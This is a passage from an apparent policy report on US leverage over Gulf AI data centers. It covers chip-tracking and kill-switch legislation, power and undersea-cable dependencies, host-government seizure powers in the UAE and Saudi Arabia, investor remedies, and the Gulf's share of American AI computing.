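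The bill could also help the Gulf countries, because it requires the department to consider recommending looser export controls for chips that have these mechanisms. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS offered a similar deal under its former "validated end user" program, in which it accepted timing checks as proof that chips had not left the intended country.

Eastland reports that Scott also approved two related bills for the defense package:

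- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- **The Match Act** would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill on rented computing, is not among the three measures that Eastland lists.

One planned bill comes much closer to an off-switch. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to require every advanced chip to verify a license before it can operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He plans to introduce the bill in 2027, when his party will control the House. Reuters reported in 2025 that such license checks would be technically harder than locating chips.

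### Would a switch be safe, and would anyone buy it?

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks. The security argument against a kill switch is that a hostile government that stole the signing keys might be able to shut down thousands of data centers at once, including American ones.

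The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It let investigators obtain the keys to private conversations. Researchers soon found a serious flaw in the chip, and few people bought it.

Advocates of tracking reply that a location check is much less intrusive. The Heritage Foundation notes that timing can confirm where a chip is without sending any other data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chips already transmit detailed telemetry, so location software requires little technical change. These are good arguments for tracking but not for remote disablement, because an off-switch is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it collects no data.

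Some researchers propose dividing control of the switch among several governments. That would make theft and abuse harder, but Ansari found no detailed design. It could also defeat Washington's purpose in the Gulf, because Washington could not use the switch against Abu Dhabi if Abu Dhabi had a veto.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, also argued in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its November decision to require tracking for some customers makes the industry's objection hard to sustain.

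The commercial objection is that buyers will avoid chips that a foreign government can track or disable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists this kind of "decoupling" among the risks of controlling AI through hardware. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to TRT World.

Tracking alone seems unlikely to drive the Gulf away from American chips. G42 volunteered cryptographic tracking, and Huawei has few chips to sell. Gulf governments would find an off-switch much harder to accept, because it would give Washington direct control over infrastructure they use. Chips with such a switch would also take years to arrive, and by then Huawei may have more to offer.

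### Could Washington already have a secret switch?

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, since a company that had built a secret switch would have reason to deny it. The trade in smuggled chips is better evidence that no switch exists. Transformer, citing the New York Times, reported that vendors in Shenzhen openly sold H100s that US law barred from China. If Washington could disable chips remotely, those would have been obvious targets, and buyers would soon have stopped buying them. Lawmakers would also have less reason to spend more than a year on a bill that only helps to locate chips.

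None of this rules out a secret off switch that an intelligence agency is saving for a crisis. Such a switch might let Washington shut down a Gulf data center in a war, but it would be of little use in a negotiation. To threaten Abu Dhabi with it, Washington would have to reveal that it existed, and customers everywhere would then have a reason to distrust American chips.

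## Who controls the electricity and the data cables?

The United States could not switch off the electricity to a Gulf data center. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, state-controlled companies run the grid, buy most of the power, and do not take orders from American agencies. The United States could make some fuel, spare parts and servicing harder to get, but the servers would probably keep running for months or years. The data cables are easier to break than the power supply, but ship anchors and Iran threaten them more than the United States does.

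### How power reaches the Abu Dhabi campus

The campus is meant to run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the US Department of Commerce. EWEC buys the output of Abu Dhabi's large power plants, and Taqa carries it over the high-voltage grid to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. In a typical data center, batteries cover the first minutes of an outage, and then diesel generators take over.

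| Source | Capacity | Start | Owner or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah nuclear plant | 5.6 GW | Running | Emirates Nuclear Energy Company (ENEC), with an 18% Korean stake |
| Al Dhafra gas plant | 1 GW | Due by May 2027 | Taqa |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1 GW around the clock | Due in 2027 | Masdar and EWEC |
| Taweelah C gas plant | 2.6 GW | Due in 2029 | Taqa (60%), Saudi and Singaporean companies (40%) |

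Taqa owns the data centers' gas plant at Al Dhafra and the company that will operate it, according to Zawya. None of the lenders Zawya names is American. AIgazine, summarizing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports four turbines of the same model at the Stargate UAE site. If these are the Al Dhafra plant's turbines, the cluster may need only a short power line, but Taqa would still control the plant.

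The solar project combines 5.2 GW of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, The National reports. Full batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours without sun. An industry source told MEED that the gas plant was designed to back up the solar project (*Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants*, 2024), so the two probably shouldn't count as 2 GW of dependable supply.

Neither will be ready by December 2026, when Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to start. That phase will have to draw on existing plants, and Barakah is the largest single one. It produces about 40 terawatt-hours a year, around a quarter of the country's needs, according to Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start in powering AI* (2026). The full 5 GW campus would use slightly more than that:

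5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 43.8 terawatt-hours a year

Taweelah C should cover part of the growth. EWEC will buy its electricity too, according to Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026).

A data center could also generate its own power. Abu Dhabi offers a "self-supply" license for this, and developers in the Gulf are considering on-site gas generators and batteries, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). This would make an operator less dependent on the grid but no less dependent on the state, which issues the license and controls most of the gas. Diesel backup gives even less independence. Marks estimates in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that it may keep a data center running for a matter of hours, and points out that a 5 GW campus cannot run on diesel.

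Outsiders have interrupted the power supply by force. In May 2026, a drone set fire to a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah nuclear plant, and one of the plant's four reactors lost its outside electricity supply. Emergency diesel generators powered the reactor until operators restored the connection soon afterward, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

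### Saudi Arabia's supply

Saudi Arabia also has a state-backed central buyer of electricity, and the state controls the main grid company. Saudi Aramco, one of Humain's two shareholders, produces the gas used to generate much of Humain's electricity.

American equipment is important to the Saudi grid. The American company GE Vernova is supplying five large gas turbines for a 3 GW expansion of the Qurayyah plant in the Eastern Province, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2025). Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power plant, so a nuclear cooperation agreement would give Washington no leverage over its electricity today.

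### What equipment suppliers could withhold

The new gas plants in Abu Dhabi rely mainly on European machines. Italy's Ansaldo Energia is supplying the Al Dhafra turbines and will service them under a long-term contract, according to Enerdata. It will also monitor the plant around the clock, as Cook (2025) reports in *Ansaldo Energia Supplies AE94.3A Turbines, Generators for Al Dhafra Plant*. Ansaldo will be able to see faults, but a Taqa company will run the turbines. Germany's Siemens Energy is equipping Taweelah C, Zawya reports. Other plants in the emirate use American turbines, including an aluminum company's power plant that GE agreed to upgrade.

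Putting Taqa on the Entity List could hold up parts and servicing from American suppliers, and from European ones whose parts have enough American content, but the turbines would keep running. Operators of large gas turbines often plan a major overhaul after roughly 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running. If Al Dhafra serves mostly as backup, it will reach that point later. A breakdown could come much sooner, but the grid has other plants.

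Transformers and cooling machines work without their makers' permission. Companies in Europe and Asia sell both, so an American refusal to sell them would not end the supply. The danger is that equipment fails when the operator has no spare, because a large transformer can take two years or more to arrive. Cooling failures are more urgent because servers can overheat within minutes, so an operator needs spare cooling capacity on site.

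### What the nuclear agreement allows

American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel only to countries that have a 123 agreement with the United States, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. The UAE signed one in 2009 and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 worked on the agreement at the Emirati embassy in Washington.

The act requires the United States to keep a right to demand back the nuclear material and equipment it supplied if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons international safeguards. A quarrel over AI would trigger neither condition. Washington could still refuse export licenses for new fuel, but the UAE has other sources:

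- **Fuel assemblies:** a Korean company makes them in South Korea, according to ENEC's *Nuclear Fuel Assemblies for the UAE*. In 2025 ENEC also ordered some from Framatome's factory in Washington State. MEES reports that these add to the Korean supply and do not replace it. The first ones were for testing, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome makes first nuclear fuel assemblies for Barakah*.
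- **Uranium and processing:** the original 15-year contracts went to six suppliers, and ConverDyn was the only American one, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE awards nuclear fuel contracts*. The others included French, Russian and British companies.

Washington might press South Korea to stop its fuel deliveries. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* notes that the reactors' Korean design draws on an American one from Westinghouse, which gives Washington some basis for this pressure. Reactors of this type usually refuel about every 18 months, so if the four units' refuelings are evenly spaced, one is due every four or five months. Without deliveries or stored fuel, the first reactor would stop within about five months and the last within about 18.

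Even then, the data centers might be the last to lose power. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would use about 1% of the country's electricity, and the Emirati government would decide how to divide whatever supply was left. A measure meant to stop the servers would hurt households, factories and desalination plants.

The times below are rough estimates.

| What stops | Who could stop it | Time before computing falls |
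|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The host government | Hours to a few days, depending on generator fuel |
| Turbine parts and servicing | Manufacturers, or governments through them | Probably one to three years |
| Transformers and cooling parts | Manufacturers, or governments through them | Months to years, when equipment fails and spares run out |
| American-made nuclear fuel | Washington | No effect while Korean deliveries continue |
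| All nuclear fuel deliveries | Several governments together | Reactors stop over about 18 months, later with stored fuel; data centers may still have power |

### What a data center can do without outside links

A data center that loses its international connections could still train a model on data already in its storage or serve Emirati ministries over the domestic network. Users in Kenya or India could not reach it, and neither could OpenAI's or Oracle's engineers in the United States. Cutting the links would therefore also prevent an American company from locking out users remotely, unless it had already done so.

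A partial cut would do much less damage, because text takes up little capacity. Suppose a million people receive answers at the same time, each at 400 characters a second, which is far faster than anyone reads. At 8 bits per character:

1,000,000 × 400 × 8 = 3.2 billion bits per second

SEA-ME-WE 5, a cable from Southeast Asia to Europe, can carry at least 36.6 trillion bits per second, according to Arab News' *Pakistan Internet services return to normal after submarine cable fault fixed*. Even with ten times as much data to cover overhead, the million users would need less than 0.1% of that capacity. Video and large transfers of training data need far more, but someone would have to cut or block nearly every route out of the UAE to isolate a chatbot service in Abu Dhabi.

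### Which cables serve the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have the Gulf's biggest AI plans, rely less on data cables through the Strait of Hormuz than press reports often suggest. Al Majalla's *US-Iran war threatens the world's digital arteries*, for instance, counts several cables in and around the strait as essential to Stargate UAE. But *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026), an analysis for the telecom research firm TeleGeography, explains that most of the UAE's submarine cables land at Fujairah, outside the strait, and most of Saudi Arabia's international capacity comes ashore on the Red Sea. Both countries also have land connections to their neighbors, though these may not have enough capacity to replace the sea cables.

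The strait matters more to Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. Five older cables run close together in the strait's Omani waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026). They carry less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth, according to The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026).

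The Red Sea is the bigger bottleneck. More than 90% of data capacity between Europe and Asia passes under it, according to *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). In September 2026 the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, captured coastal territory near the sea's southern entrance.

Most of these cables belong to groups of companies from several countries. The partners in 2Africa Pearls, an unfinished Gulf extension of a cable around Africa, include Meta, Vodafone, Orange and China Mobile International. On shore, the cables connect to national telecom companies in which the Gulf states hold large stakes. SEA-ME-WE 6, also unfinished, is supposed to cross more than 1,000 km of Saudi Arabia on the network of the Saudi company stc, according to Antena 3's *Prin Strâmtoarea Ormuz și Marea Roșie nu trece doar petrol*. That route would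 avoid the Red Sea but give the Saudi government control over more of the traffic.

### What happened when cables broke

| Date | Place | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Red Sea | Three cables, after a ship damaged by the Houthis dragged its anchor | Six months |
| September 2025 | Red Sea | Four cables, probably by accident | Five months for three; the fourth was still out of service in March 2026 |
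| November 2026 | Off Pakistan | SEA-ME-WE 5 | About ten days |

The 2024 cuts disrupted about a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*. CSIS counts four cut cables, but Mauldin's figure of three is more credible because TeleGeography tracks individual cables. In 2025 the internet became very slow in parts of the Middle East, India and Pakistan. Both incidents caused congestion and delays but did not isolate the Gulf.

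The repair times differ mainly because of access. A repair ship needs permits and has to stay still while it works, which is dangerous in a war zone. Off Pakistan, technicians found the fault on November 18 and had fixed it by November 28, according to BOL News' *PTA restores normal internet services across Pakistan*. If Hormuz were closed, repairs inside the Gulf could depend on a single ship. Mauldin found in March that only one of the Emirati company e-Marine's five vessels was in the Gulf.

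Iran has repeatedly threatened the cables and said in May that it would charge fees for them. By late May, nobody had damaged a cable in the Strait of Hormuz (Cochrane, *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, 2026). In the fall, the maritime analysis firm Windward tracked four Iran-linked ships that lingered over cables in the Gulf of Oman and at times switched off their tracking systems. Windward said the ships might have been mapping the routes or placing explosives (LB.ua, *Повязані з Іраном судна кружляли над підводними кабелями після погроз Тегерана*, 2026). Although this does not prove sabotage, it is a warning for the UAE because cables to Fujairah cross the same waters.

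### Who could lawfully cut the links

The Emirati and Saudi governments could order their telecom companies to disconnect a cable where it comes ashore. That would also hurt local banks, airlines and any neighbors whose traffic used the cable. If Riyadh closed its land routes as well, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar would lose an important backup. To pressure one operator, a host government could block only the fiber to that operator's data center, which would spare almost everyone else.

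Washington has no similar authority in the Gulf. It licenses cables that land in the United States, and the Gulf's cables land in Asia, Africa and Europe. It could forbid American companies to help build or repair them, but existing cables would keep working until they broke. Sabotage in peacetime would be hard to defend legally, since the United States belongs to an 1884 treaty that makes it a crime to break a submarine cable on the high seas. It would also hurt American companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use nearly three-quarters of the world's international internet capacity, according to СЕГА's *Boйнaтa в Близĸия Изтoĸ мoжe дa "cĸъca" интepнeт*.

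The United States would have little reason to disrupt the data cables. Where an American company runs the servers, that company can disconnect a data center's customers by closing their accounts, without slowing the internet for the rest of the region.

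## What could a host government do to a data center on its soil?

A host government could shut down a data center within hours, and emergency powers would probably let it take possession within days. Getting useful work out of the machines would take longer, and the American operator might delete its models first. The host would probably start with much milder measures, such as delaying a permit or withholding a visa, which put pressure on the operator without starting an open dispute.

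### From late permits to seizure

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese competitors or try to seize the chips. They also have quieter options. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Legal basis | Speed | Could the host disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower permits | Ordinary licensing powers | Weeks to months | Easily, as bureaucracy |
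| Higher electricity tariffs | Ordinary regulation, within the limits of the supply contract | Months | Partly, by charging all large users more |
| Priority for local customers | Contracts with G42 or Humain; emergency orders | Days to months | Partly, as a shortage of capacity |
| Fewer staff visas | Immigration law | Weeks to two years | Easily |
| Court orders for data | Criminal and security law | Days to weeks | No, but a court could order secrecy |
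| Power rationing | Grid rules; emergency orders | Minutes to hours | Yes, for a short time |
| Ban on removing equipment | Customs law; UAE mobilization law | The same day | Yes, as a customs inspection |
| State administration | UAE martial law; the Saudi king's emergency powers | Days | No |
| Seizure | The same emergency powers, or expropriation law | Days, or about ten months for Saudi land under ordinary law | No |

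The Emirati government could apply some of this pressure without passing a law. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, could refuse to hand over the next data hall at Stargate UAE until OpenAI and Oracle gave Emirati customers priority. The two American companies would then have a contract dispute, and Washington would struggle to prove that the Emirati government was behind it.

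The UAE could disrupt a data center by refusing to renew work visas, because so many of the country's technical staff are foreign. Only around 15% of its AI talent studied in the country, compared with more than 50% in Saudi Arabia, according to a workforce report cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Emirati work visas commonly last two years, so an operator could lose about half its foreign staff within a year if the authorities stopped renewing them. In 2021 an investor, Amir Masood Taheri, began arbitration against the UAE over its failure to renew his residence permit, according to UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates*, a list of investment disputes kept by the UN's trade and development body.

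A host government could easily blame a power cut on grid strain for an afternoon in August, when air conditioning use is high, but not for a month while neighboring customers still have power. An operator that believed the cut was an ordinary fault would also have no reason to make concessions, so the host would have to tell it privately what it wanted.

A ban on removing equipment would matter most for servers that an American company owns, such as Microsoft's. The owner would struggle to ship out a large data center's servers before customs officers noticed. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, for example, would hold about 103,000 chips in about 1,430 racks. At roughly 1.4 tonnes each, those racks would weigh 2,000 tonnes.

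### Emergency powers in the UAE

The UAE constitution protects private property but lets the state take it in the public interest, under a law and for "equitable consideration", according to Constitute's *Article 21 of the Constitution*. The broadest such law is the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009). The president proposes martial law, the cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates approve it, and a federal decree brings it into force, with no required waiting period. War, armed aggression or a need to secure the armed forces' supplies is sufficient grounds, so Iran's attacks in 2026 would have qualified.

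Under martial law the authorities may temporarily seize "any facility, institution, company, store, building, or movable item" for appropriate compensation. That covers the data center, the company that runs it and the servers. The authorities may also:

- expel foreigners whom they consider a security threat;
- censor internet communications;
- order people to do particular work for pay.

In principle, the state could order an engineer to keep a cluster running, and anyone who disobeys such an order can face up to two years in prison. If the engineer were American, the order would probably cause a bigger crisis than the seizure.

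Martial law lasts up to six months, but the government can renew it for as long as the emergency continues. A "temporary" seizure could therefore last for much of a chip's useful life. The law contains no method for calculating compensation, and the special martial courts do not hear civil claims.

A companion law on general mobilization lets the state confiscate property and factories for fair compensation, according to The National's *If the UAE came under attack*. The law also requires military permission to export materials useful to the armed forces, which could easily include AI chips. The state may freeze the assets of citizens of countries its security council names, presumably enemy states.

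Peacetime rules are less settled. A new federal civil code replaced the old one in June 2026, according to Chambers' *Real Estate 2026* (2026), and individual emirates have their own rules on taking land. Free zones, where foreign companies operate under special business rules, do not necessarily protect those companies from expropriation. Dubai's 2022 expropriation law covers its free zones, as TRENDS MENA reported, though it does not apply to the campus in Abu Dhabi.

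### Saudi law has a slow route and a fast one

Saudi Arabia gives investors stronger protection on paper. Its *Investment Law* (2024), as translated by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, forbids confiscation without a final court ruling. The state may expropriate an investment only in the public interest, by legal procedure and for fair compensation. The law protects contractual rights and licenses as well as physical property, and investors in special economic zones must receive at least the same rights.

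The investment ministry can also suspend a foreign investment to protect national security. It must have "objective grounds" and respect the kingdom's treaties. The investor has 30 days to appeal to a court. A suspension could stop an American company from operating its data center without taking its property.

A separate Saudi law on taking real estate, in force since January 2026, would let the state take a data center's building but not the servers inside. *Saudi Arabia's 2025 Expropriation Law*, by Anani and Alwazani, lists deadlines that add up to 300 days: 60 to decide on a request, 60 to record what is on the site, 90 to value it, and 90 to pay and transfer the title. The agency that wants the land must have the money before it starts, and it pays market value plus 20%. The state can instead occupy a property for up to three years, renewable once, for its rental value plus 20%.

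In a crisis, the Saudi king could move much faster. The *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) allows him to take "urgent measures" against a threat to the country's security or interests. During a war or declared emergency, the state can temporarily suspend parts of the Basic Law, including its protection of property. A Saudi court would be unlikely to reverse a royal decision at such a time.

At Humain's sites, the government could tell the state-controlled company to stop serving an American client, without seizing anything.

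### Denying, using or copying

If the host only wants to deny computing to Americans, it can easily do so by cutting the electricity, blocking the fiber or locking the doors. In late 2026, American companies would lose little because they have little of their computing in the Gulf.

Using the machines is harder if an American company holds the administrator accounts and locks the host out. The host would still have physical possession, and with a competent team it could rebuild the system roughly like this:

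1. Keep the cooling and power running, with help from the local company that maintains the building.
2. Take over the small management computers in each server, which can restart the machine and install new software.
3. Erase the disks and install a free operating system, with copies of Nvidia's drivers saved before the dispute.
4. Rebuild the network so that thousands of chips can work together.
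5. Load a model whose weights are available for download.

Firmware passwords could lock the host out of some servers, and a mistake with liquid cooling could ruin others. The work would probably take weeks, or months if most of the foreign engineers left. It would be easier in Saudi Arabia, where Humain's own staff already run its systems. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ significantly in how much operational control the American side has.

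A host government could also try to steal private model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in the United States, so that a stolen disk is useless. But the servers need a decrypted copy in memory to run the model. Someone with physical access might be able to extract that copy, though newer chips have protections that make this difficult.

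A sudden seizure is a poor way to get a copy of a model's weights. If the host cuts the power, the servers lose the data in memory almost immediately. If it cuts only the network, the operator can no longer erase the model from abroad, but may have set the servers to shut down when they lose contact. A host that wanted the weights would do better to copy them secretly while relations were good, with the help of an employee who had access. Just Security argues that the July 2026 export rule made such theft harder to prevent, because Washington now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

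A host government can get customer data more easily than model weights if the operator holds the encryption keys locally, because a court can order the operator's local staff to hand the data over. If only the customer has the keys, the government gets encrypted files it can't read. Stealing weights gains the government only the stolen model's advantage over the best one it could download legally, and the weights lose value quickly as newer models come out.

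### What a seized cluster would still be worth

After a seizure the host would lose official software updates, replacement processors, access to new private models and most of its American customers.

The machines would keep running, though. At the price that Epoch AI assumes, about $40,000 per processor, the 103,000 chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE would cost around $4.1 billion new. If 5% of them failed each year and the host could not replace any, about 88,000 would still work after three years:

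103,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 88,000

That is about one chip for every 125 people in the UAE. The chips could translate documents, read medical scans and answer questions for the whole government. A host with modest ambitions could benefit for several years from seizing them, but the UAE wants to sell computing to the world.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar struggle over mines and oil fields in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it can choose another country, so the host offers low taxes and generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it. By then the risk of failure has passed, local staff have learned the business, and the host no longer thinks the company should keep so much of the profit. The host raises taxes, asks for a stake or takes over the mine. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", because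 the original terms become obsolete after the company has invested.

Aramco fits the theory well. American oil companies won a concession in Saudi Arabia in 1933 and spent decades building the industry. The government took 25% of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and had full ownership by 1980. It compensated the companies, which continued to buy Saudi oil and provide services. An American was chief executive until 1988. By taking over in stages, the Saudis kept the expertise and the customers while they trained their own managers.

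*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares those concessions with today's AI deals. The oil companies' exclusive rights to land limited the host states' control of their own territory, and dependence on foreign AI companies could limit it in a similar way. But the paper also notes that oil companies came to the Middle East for a resource that was already there, while AI companies bring the valuable resource with them.

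Saudi oil was still in the ground after the Americans had lost ownership, and drilling technology changed slowly. A chip installed in 2026 will be well behind the newest ones by 2030, and its replacement will probably have to come from an American company again. Each new generation of chips gives Washington another chance to bargain, so the investor's side does not steadily weaken, contrary to Vernon's theory.

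At Stargate UAE, Vernon's theory applies partly in reverse, because the Emiratis have put up much of the capital that cannot move, while Nvidia can sell its next chips to someone else. Microsoft is closer to the investor Vernon described, since it is spending its own money on infrastructure in the UAE.

Still, the host keeps one lasting advantage. A power plant can run for decades, so an American company wanting to put new chips in the same building will need the host's agreement again.

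Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warn that the United States could create a dependence as long and destructive as its dependence on Gulf oil. That is less likely because chips have short lives. Unlike oil importers, who could not move the oil fields, American companies could install replacement chips outside the Gulf, and most of the dependence would then fade within several years.

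### What happened at Nexperia

The Netherlands used a milder form of takeover on September 30, 2025. According to CMS, its economy minister took de facto control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, because he feared that knowledge and production would move to China. He acted under a 1952 law, and the order could last at most a year, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

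The Dutch minister gained the power to block or reverse harmful decisions by Nexperia while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He did not seize the factories. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under an administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had started that case, and the government denies any part in it in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The judges did not assess the minister's order, according to the court's explanation, De Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*.

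China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which assembled and tested its chips, and carmakers around the world ran short of them. On November 19, seven weeks after the takeover, the minister temporarily lifted his order. Deliveries had only partly resumed by December, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The court's measures lasted longer. In February 2026, it ordered an investigation into the company and left the shares with the administrator (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*).

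The Dutch government could control Nexperia on Dutch soil, but it could not make the company's Chinese plants cooperate. A Gulf government that took over an American data center could not make Nvidia or OpenAI cooperate either. But it would have more time, because an installed cluster can keep producing answers without another delivery, whereas Nexperia needed the Chinese plants to finish its products before it could sell them.

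### What an American owner could recover

An American company's remedies depend on what it owns. Microsoft could claim compensation if its servers were seized. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, OpenAI would probably have only a claim for breach of contract. Saudi law could protect an American company's contractual rights as an investment, but a customer that only rents computing might not count as an investor.

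Many large contracts send disputes to arbitration outside the host country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both belong to the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards. But a case can take several years, and by the time a company wins, its chips will have lost most of their value. The company can realistically expect compensation, but not the return of a working data center.

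An investment treaty would let a company bring a claim directly against the host state even without an arbitration clause in its contract. The United States has never concluded one with Saudi Arabia, according to Invest Riyadh's *Saudi Arabia Investment Protection*, an unofficial guide, and it apparently has none with the UAE. UNCTAD's *Saudi Arabia* lists a US-Saudi trade and investment framework from 2003, but such agreements generally provide for talks between governments and do not let companies sue. American investors therefore have less legal protection than many of their competitors. The insurance broker Willis Towers Watson rated the risk of expropriation in Saudi Arabia as low in late 2024, and counted investment treaties as additional security for most foreign investors there.

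An American company can sometimes get treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host, such as Switzerland or Spain in the Saudi case. It has to do this before a dispute is foreseeable, because tribunals tend to reject claims from companies that reorganize afterward. Even with a treaty, a tribunal may not hear the claim. In July 2025 a tribunal declined jurisdiction over an expropriation claim against the UAE, according to UNCTAD's list of disputes, and proceedings to annul that decision are pending.

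Political risk insurance can cover expropriation, usually after a waiting period of several months. It works less well against late permits or power rationing, because the owner would have to show that these amounted to expropriation. Cover for war damage is usually separate, and Just Security's cost model assumes that it adds 0.5% of a Gulf site's capital cost each year, or $25 million for a $5 billion site.

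Washington's most powerful response would be to freeze the host's assets in the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president do this after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Sheikh Tahnoon alone controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. The $4.1 billion of chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE would be worth less than 0.3% of that. Only part of the money is in the United States, but the Emiratis could still lose far more there than they could gain by taking the chips.

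A freeze stops the host from using its money but gives none of it to the injured company. President Carter froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. American companies had to wait until the two governments settled in 1981, and a tribunal in The Hague then spent years deciding what Iran owed them.

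## How much would America lose if Gulf computing were withheld?

In late 2026 the United States would lose almost nothing, because American companies have very little AI computing in the Gulf. If Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW in early 2028, it will hold about 2% of the AI computing that American companies control. The full 5 GW campus might hold 5% to 7% around 2030. Losing that much would cost billions of dollars and could badly hurt a single company. But the country could probably absorb the loss, unless the Gulf sites were being used for work that nobody could do elsewhere.

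### The Gulf's share of American computing

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 working on 8-bit numbers, and newer chips count for more. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 103,000 chips in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would equal 253,000 H100e.

The world had around 20 million H100e in early 2026, according to Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. American cloud providers held about 16 million of them, or 80%, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The five largest alone owned 71% at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the American total starts at 16 million at the end of 2025 and keeps growing at that rate, it will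 reach:

- End of 2026: 16 million × 2.6 ≈ 42 million H100e
- End of 2027: 42 million × 2.6 ≈ 108 million H100e

| Gulf capacity in operation | Gulf computing | American-controlled total | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE in late November 2026 | None confirmed | About 42 million H100e | About 0% |
| 200 MW, expected in December 2026 | 253,000 H100e | About 42 million H100e | 0.6% |
| 1 GW, expected around January 2028 | 2.02 million H100e | About 108 million H100e | 1.9% |
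| 5 GW, perhaps around 2030 | 5 to 7 GW of electricity | At least 100 GW of electricity | 5% to 7% |

The table leaves out smaller sites, but including them would not change the result much. Even if G42 and Humain were already running all 70,000 GB300s that Washington approved for them in November 2025, those chips would add about 172,000 H100e, or 0.4% of the American total, and many of them would serve Gulf customers.

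The 1 GW estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions. It counts delivered chips, some of which still lack a building or a power connection. If a third were idle for that reason and the total only doubled in 2027, Stargate UAE's share would be 3.6%.

The same method doesn't work for the 5 GW campus's share, because the later phases have no firm schedule or chip orders, but electricity gives a rough idea. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that AI data centers in the United States could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current growth continues. The campus would add 5 GW to that, or up to 7 GW if the announced figure covers only the computing hardware and not cooling. The share would be lower if G42 kept a fifth of the campus, as the reported 2025 terms allow, or if American companies built a lot of data centers in other countries.

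A forecast with a different method gives a similar result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11% of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade. It lists almost 24 GW of large projects in those countries, including 5 GW in the UAE and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. If each country's share matched its announcements, the two Gulf states would have about 4% of the world total:

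(8.5 ÷ 24) × 11% ≈ 4%

### Why some figures are much higher

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the UAE with 23.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), second only to the United States. That is more than the world had in early 2026. The figure is plausible only if it includes clusters that developers have announced but not built.

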